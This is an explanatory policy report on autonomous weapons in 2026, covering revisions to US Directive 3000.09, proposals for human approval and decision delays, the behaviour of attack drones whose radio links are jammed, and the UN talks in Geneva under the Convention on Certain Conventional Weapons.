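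Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* on 8 June that President Trump was directing the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without releasing it, as happened with the targeting doctrine. Congress could also act. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

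The Pentagon is trying to field autonomous weapons sooner. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027.

Two days before announcing the command, Hegseth signed a memo on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The military services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon. That is sensible, since a base without a working defence is in danger too, but a short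 deadline gives reviewers less time to find out whether an operator can stop the system.

The missing definitions also mattered in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic held that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The directive has no category called "fully autonomous", and its autonomous weapons include those with a supervisor who can intervene. If "fully autonomous" means that nobody can intervene, a ban on such weapons would still allow supervised ones. Requiring humans to make the final decision would forbid any weapon that selects its own target, supervised or not, unless switching on an automatic mode counts as that decision.

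### Does judgement come before the shot?

The directive requires a design that *allows* people to exercise judgement, but not one that ensures they do. A commander might switch on an automatic mode without checking where friendly aircraft are, and the weapon would still fire. The policy can be criticised for demanding judgement without a mechanism to ensure that people exercise it in time.

Defenders of the directive can point to its other requirements. The military services must certify that operators have the necessary training. Before a weapon is fielded, officials must verify that the weapon, its displays and the training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement. Commanders must use the weapon in the ways it was tested and approved for. Together these duties make it more likely that a competent person has thought about the attack beforehand.

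These requirements do not cover what the operator knows at the moment of firing. A mechanism in the weapon could help, for example by starting its automatic mode only after the operator had entered a time limit, an area and the known positions of friendly forces, and by switching that mode off when the information became too old. Testers could also include friendly aircraft in simulated attacks and count how often operators stopped a wrongful shot in time. Reviewers could cite the word "demonstrated" to demand such a test, but a weapon exempt from senior review may never face that demand.

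### A minimum delay

Another proposal is a minimum decision delay, which would make a weapon wait a set number of seconds between selecting a target and firing, so that the operator is guaranteed time to veto the shot. The main objection is that an opponent might not accept such a delay and would therefore shoot first.

How serious the delay is depends on the distance. Suppose two armed vehicles spot each other 3 kilometres apart, with missiles that fly at 300 metres per second. If one fires immediately and the other waits 20 seconds, the first missile arrives after 10 seconds, before the second vehicle has fired. Between two ships 100 kilometres apart, the same missile takes more than five minutes, so a ship that waits 20 seconds still has plenty of time to fire back. Against a bridge or a parked aircraft, the delay may not matter.

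A treaty binding both sides would be hard to verify, because the delay would probably be a software setting that a soldier could change after the inspectors had left. But a country doesn't need its opponent's consent to use a delay where there is time to spare, and it would have its own reason to, since the veto could save its pilots.

A delay helps only if the operator can learn something during it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute but lacked the information to recognise the aircraft.

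A fixed number is also a crude rule for air defence. The system could instead hold fire until the last moment an interceptor would still work, much as the F-16's recovery system waits before it pulls up. This gives the operator as much time as the attack allows. But if the interceptor misses, there may be no time for a second shot, which most commanders would want against a single missile heading for a city.

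### Approval for every lethal act

The strictest proposal is to require a person to approve each use of lethal force. Campaigners have long called for "meaningful human control", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he calls "morally repugnant". (Governments have discussed the subject in Geneva for more than a decade.)

Horowitz replies that "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have, let alone unguided ones. Nobody controls an artillery shell after it leaves the gun. But this only counters a demand for constant control, not one for approval, because a gun's crew normally chooses where to aim. A better objection to requiring approval is that approving shots one by one during a saturation attack would let most of the missiles through. Jamming creates a similar problem, since a weapon that cannot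 contact its operator would have to give up its attack.

Neither objection requires giving up approval everywhere. A rule could exempt the defence of crewed ships and staffed bases against incoming missiles, but require approval for attacks on people and for any other attack where the operator has a link and enough time. This would be stricter than the directive, which bars weapons exempt from senior review from targeting people but lets senior officials approve other autonomous weapons that do.

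Such a rule would do little good if the approver lacked the time or information to check the target. The military would also have to forgo some attacks when communications failed. But if a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, as the Pentagon told Bloomberg, adding a version of that promise to the revised directive would barely change current practice. It would mainly restrict the future systems that the April doctrine describes.

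## Attack drones that lose their radio link

A rule that a person must approve every attack works only while that person can communicate with the weapon. In the war in Ukraine, both armies jam radio links so heavily that pilots often lose contact with a drone just before it reaches its target. Unlike a rescue robot, which can usually wait or turn back without endangering anyone, a drone with a warhead may kill someone whatever it does next. People therefore have to decide before launch what it may do without a pilot's control.

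### How jamming breaks supervision

A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out a radio signal with noise. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so the transmitter closer to the drone has the advantage. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone, and an enemy vehicle 500 metres ahead of the drone carries a jammer of equal power. The jammer is 20 times closer, so its noise reaches the drone 20² = 400 times as strong as the pilot's commands. At 100 metres the ratio is 10,000. Armies put jammers on the things they most want to protect, so the link tends to fail in the last seconds of an attack. Hills and trees can also block the signal as the drone dives.

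Commands and video usually travel on separate channels, and either can fail first. If only the command channel fails, the pilot can't stop the attack even while watching it on video. A pilot can still send an abort command after losing only the video, but no longer knows whether there is a reason to.

Designers can try to preserve the link. The radio can hop between frequencies, a second drone can relay the signal from higher up, or the drone can unreel an optical fibre, which jamming cannot affect. The fibre keeps a person in control until impact, but it limits the range and can snag.

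A drone can also be built to operate without the link. Because jammers also block satellite navigation, some drones navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. Some steer themselves into the target. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, reports that most systems there use autonomy for tasks like these and that few select targets independently.

### Following a target or choosing one

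In the simpler kind of autonomous attack, the pilot chooses a target vehicle by marking it on the video image, and software steers the drone towards it. While the link holds, the pilot can call the drone off until a second or two before impact. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link 500 metres from the target, nobody supervises the last 20 seconds. In that time the vehicle's crew could climb out with their hands up, or an ambulance could stop beside it. The software may also lose its lock and start following a lorry that passes in front of the target.

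A searching drone is given an area and a description of its target, such as a set of tank images. It may leave radio range long before it finds anything, and its operators cannot call it off after that. If it attacks half an hour later, the last human decision will be half an hour old, and no human will have considered the particular object it hits.

Drones that follow a chosen target and drones that search for one can share the same airframe, camera and computer. If a drone loses sight of its chosen tank and looks for another, it becomes a searching drone, so its software should prevent the switch unless someone has authorised the search.

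If the link does not return, the drone can abort, loiter, destroy itself or continue the attack. Aborting means flying to a place chosen beforehand, which a small drone near the end of its battery may not reach. Loitering allows time for contact to resume, but a jammer beside the target will keep the link down for as long as the drone stays close. Self-destruction keeps the weapon out of enemy hands but scatters fragments over anyone below.

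Letting a drone continue its attack after it loses the link is easiest to defend when the human decision is recent. A drone that loses contact 5 seconds before reaching a tank does almost exactly what its pilot intended if it continues. Once a drone has searched alone for half an hour, the case for continuing depends on whether the conditions its commander relied on still hold, and the drone probably cannot check most of them.

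### Drones in use

Terminal guidance, in which a drone follows a marked target, is the best-established way to continue an attack without a radio link. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says the small guidance module it sells lets a drone finish an attack despite jamming once the pilot has locked on to the target, though the company has a commercial interest in that claim.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with small drones launched from lorries nearby. Video and satellite images confirm that the attack wrecked bombers on the ground. By the SBU's own account, operators flew the drones remotely, and some that lost their signal continued under software control along a planned route to their assigned targets. Parked bombers suit this method because they have a distinctive shape, stand on a military airfield and rarely move at short notice.

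Ukrainian military intelligence says the V2U, a Russian attack drone, can search for and select targets by itself. The agency published details of the drone's components, including a computer powerful enough to run image recognition. The hardware makes the claim plausible but does not prove that software chose the target on any particular flight, and the agency is not a neutral source because Ukraine is at war with Russia.

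Ukraine's Octopus interceptor attacks other drones in the air. The Cipher Brief writes that its design does not require a person to approve each interception, and compares it with the supervised weapons in US policy. This account describes the design rather than what happened in combat.

| Drone | Who picks the target | Last chance to call it off | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones with terminal guidance | The pilot | When the link fails, often seconds before impact | Use is well established; performance figures come mainly from makers and users |
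| June 2025 airfield drones | Planners and pilots | When the link fails | Attack confirmed; autonomous finish claimed by the SBU |
| V2U | Software, allegedly | When the link fails, possibly before it has found a target | Alleged by Ukrainian military intelligence |
| Octopus | Software, under rules set in advance | Shortly before impact, if a supervisor has a working link | Reported in an opinion article |

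The Turkish outlet Anews points out that outsiders often cannot tell from public information how much people were involved in a given attack. Armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to activists quoted in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

People can also be rushed when they choose targets. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds around the clock. People still validate the targets, but the publication questions at what volume they can no longer do so meaningfully. A drone that follows a badly checked target is under little more human control than one that finds its own.

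### A drone as a target, and a person

An interceptor that attacks an uncrewed drone by mistake usually destroys some equipment. Suppose an attacking drone that got through would kill two people on average, and the wreckage from a needless interception would kill 0.02. By the earlier threshold formula, intercepting is then the better choice if the chance that the threat is real exceeds about 1%. But if software has to decide whether to kill a person, a mistaken attack kills someone. Even if each enemy soldier it spared went on to kill 0.25 people on average, the software would need to be at least 80% sure that its target was an enemy soldier.

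The law of war forbids killing a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, however large the expected benefit, but a sensor can easily misread the behaviour that indicates either condition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that police forces might adopt such weapons, and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them.

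The danger with interceptors is that they may mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved a similar confusion. Restricting interceptors to airspace closed to crewed aircraft would reduce that risk without requiring a person to approve every shot. As with a salvo of missiles, approving each shot in a mass drone attack could get people killed, The Cipher Brief argues, though it gives no figures.

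### Limits set before the launch

Once an attack drone loses its radio link, people can control it only through limits they set beforehand. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that even when the link works, a commander's limits on area, time and targets can have more effect than an operator's last-minute intervention.

Governments have been trying to agree on such limits in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively harmful or indiscriminate effects. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft dated 18 December from the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target parameters.

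The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures states should take to ensure it, but does not define how much judgement or control a given context needs. One measure is a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. The others can be applied to a hypothetical mission.

An army believes that enemy rocket launchers are hidden in a wood 18 kilometres away, beyond the reach of its radios. It plans to send a drone that flies at 30 metres per second, so the trip takes 10 minutes. A reconnaissance aircraft photographed the wood 15 minutes before the launch, and the pictures showed no civilians. The commander is willing to rely on pictures up to 30 minutes old.

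The commander restricts the drone to rocket launchers, which are always military equipment. A broader category such as "lorries near the wood" would include vehicles that are military targets only while they carry ammunition. The ICRC gives the similar example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers but has returned to civilian use by the time of the strike. The restriction doesn't protect the launcher's crew, who would probably die in the attack.

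A programmed boundary can limit the drone's search to the wood and the fields around it, which measure 2 kilometres by 900 metres, and exclude the village beyond them. If the software mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for launchers, a search that includes the village's 40 lorries and tractors has a 33% chance of at least one false detection, compared with 3% for a search of the wood and fields, where perhaps three such vehicles pass through. The boundary works only if the drone can determine its position accurately. With satellite navigation jammed, its estimate may be wrong by 150 metres, so the programmed boundary must lie 150 metres inside the real one. That leaves an area of 1.7 by 0.6 kilometres, or about 1 square kilometre, to search.

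**Duration.** The pictures will be 25 minutes old when the drone arrives, so it is allowed to search for 5 minutes. If its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide, it can search 0.36 square kilometres a minute. It would finish the area in about 3 minutes and have time for a second look. An area of 8 square kilometres would take 22 minutes, so the time limit restricts how much ground one drone can cover.

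**Number of engagements.** A drone with one warhead can attack only once. If the army sends four that cannot communicate, none of them knows what the others have hit. All four could attack the same launcher or, because they run the same software, mistake the same timber lorry for one. To avoid this, the commander could give each drone its own part of the wood to search, or send the second only after seeing what the first one did.

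**The drone may not change its own mission.** If the wood is empty, the drone may not move on to the next one. It also may not add fuel tankers to its targets, even if it has learned that they often stand beside launchers. The draft prohibits only "significant" changes without human intervention, so the drone could still alter its search pattern or fly around a tree.

States should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Only the second option works for this drone, because a radio command would not reach it. A timer that ends the mission 15 minutes after launch needs no link, but the commander still has to choose whether the drone then explodes or disarms itself. Exploding over empty fields leaves less behind, but disarming is safer if the wind has carried the drone over the village.

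Even with all these limits, an attack could still kill a farmer who drives a lorry loaded with pipes into the wood after the photograph is taken. The limits make such an error less likely and reduce its scale, but they cannot detect it. The draft also contains no numbers, so a commander could accept pictures three hours old and still apply every measure on the list, although the attack might then break the general rules on precautions.

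### What survived until September

The group adopted its final set of elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down" and says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

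| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | International law, especially the law of war | Only the law of war, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | "Due regard" for ethical considerations | Reference removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
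| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from both if a weapon cannot be used lawfully | Paragraph removed |
| Changes of mission by the weapon | None that are significant without human intervention | Absent, according to France |

In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that he removed the paragraph on manufacture because some delegations rejected treaty language such as "shall", and softer wording risked weakening existing duties.

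The row on changes of mission is less certain than the others. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye was still recording its interpretation of a paragraph about mission parameters. The group may have deleted the provision that evening, or France may have meant that it had too little substance. If the group did delete it, no specific provision in the elements would bar the drone from moving on to the next wood, though an attack there would still have to comply with the law of war.

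An earlier version required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December text omitted these requirements, and Human Rights Watch objected. The July 2026 draft restored them, but negotiators removed them again in the final negotiations. Their removal weakens the other limits, because a commander who cannot predict how the software will classify a timber lorry cannot choose a sensible area or duration.

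The new wording on the human role may matter less. The United States had objected that the December phrase was a new term and not a requirement of existing law (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the new one because it makes clear that humans exercise the control (United Nations transcript). Italy added that humans may exercise it directly or indirectly, which seems to allow control through limits set in advance.

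The definition became more precise. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair recorded that it depends on what a weapon can do, not on what it was designed to do. He also distinguished, as the US directive does, between a specific group of targets and a class of targets. A weapon that selects its own targets within a class meets the definition. The drone in the example would too, because its commander has named only a class of target and a place to look.

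### What each side wants

The ICRC wants a ban on any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. It would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The December draft similarly limited targets to "military objects", but that limit was gone by July.

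Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the others (Anews). Both organisations' proposals might allow the rocket-launcher mission if its effects were predictable enough, but would prohibit the V2U if it selects people rather than vehicles.

Many governments want a treaty. Austria said in September that humans "must always remain in control" and that another round of discussion would solve nothing. South Africa also called for a negotiating mandate. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of binding and non-binding parts. The chair told Al-Monitor (2026) that supporters of new rules argue existing law leaves gaps in accountability because it places duties on states and individuals, not on machines.

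Russia replied in September that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions. It regards human control as important but would let each state choose the "specific forms and methods". The United States also argues that existing law suffices. It wants the group to explain in more detail how that law applies to these weapons and to identify measures that help states comply. India warned against stigmatising the technology.

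Türkiye's objection is the most relevant to jammed drones. It told the group that references to human judgement should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed treating the elements as a basis for a binding treaty. Constant control is impossible once a drone has lost its link, but the ICRC's proposed rules do not require it, since they mainly limit what a weapon may attack. A treaty could allow unsupervised flight while prohibiting attacks on people.

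Russia's proposal to leave the methods to each state would make it hard for outsiders to check whether a state had set any serious limits. They can rarely reconstruct a drone's area, timer or target list from its wreckage, and without common rules on records or testing, they would have little other evidence.

### The November 2026 conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the elements. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. By September, 70 of the treaty's 128 parties supported negotiations. No major military power led the seven countries that formally proposed negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

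The CCW decides by consensus, so any single member can block a proposal that has majority support. The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the members settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The Associated Press reported the verb as "elaborate".

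The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to work on an instrument about applying the law of war to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026.

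The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". The critics have good reason to doubt that two more years will produce a treaty, because the consensus rule and the main objections remain. But the new mandate is for an instrument, rather than just elements of one as before.

States that want binding rules could also turn to the UN General Assembly, which can launch treaty talks by majority vote. Neither Russia nor the United States could block those talks alone, but neither would have to join the resulting treaty. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee that, according to the ICRC's statement in Anews, called for negotiations on an instrument.
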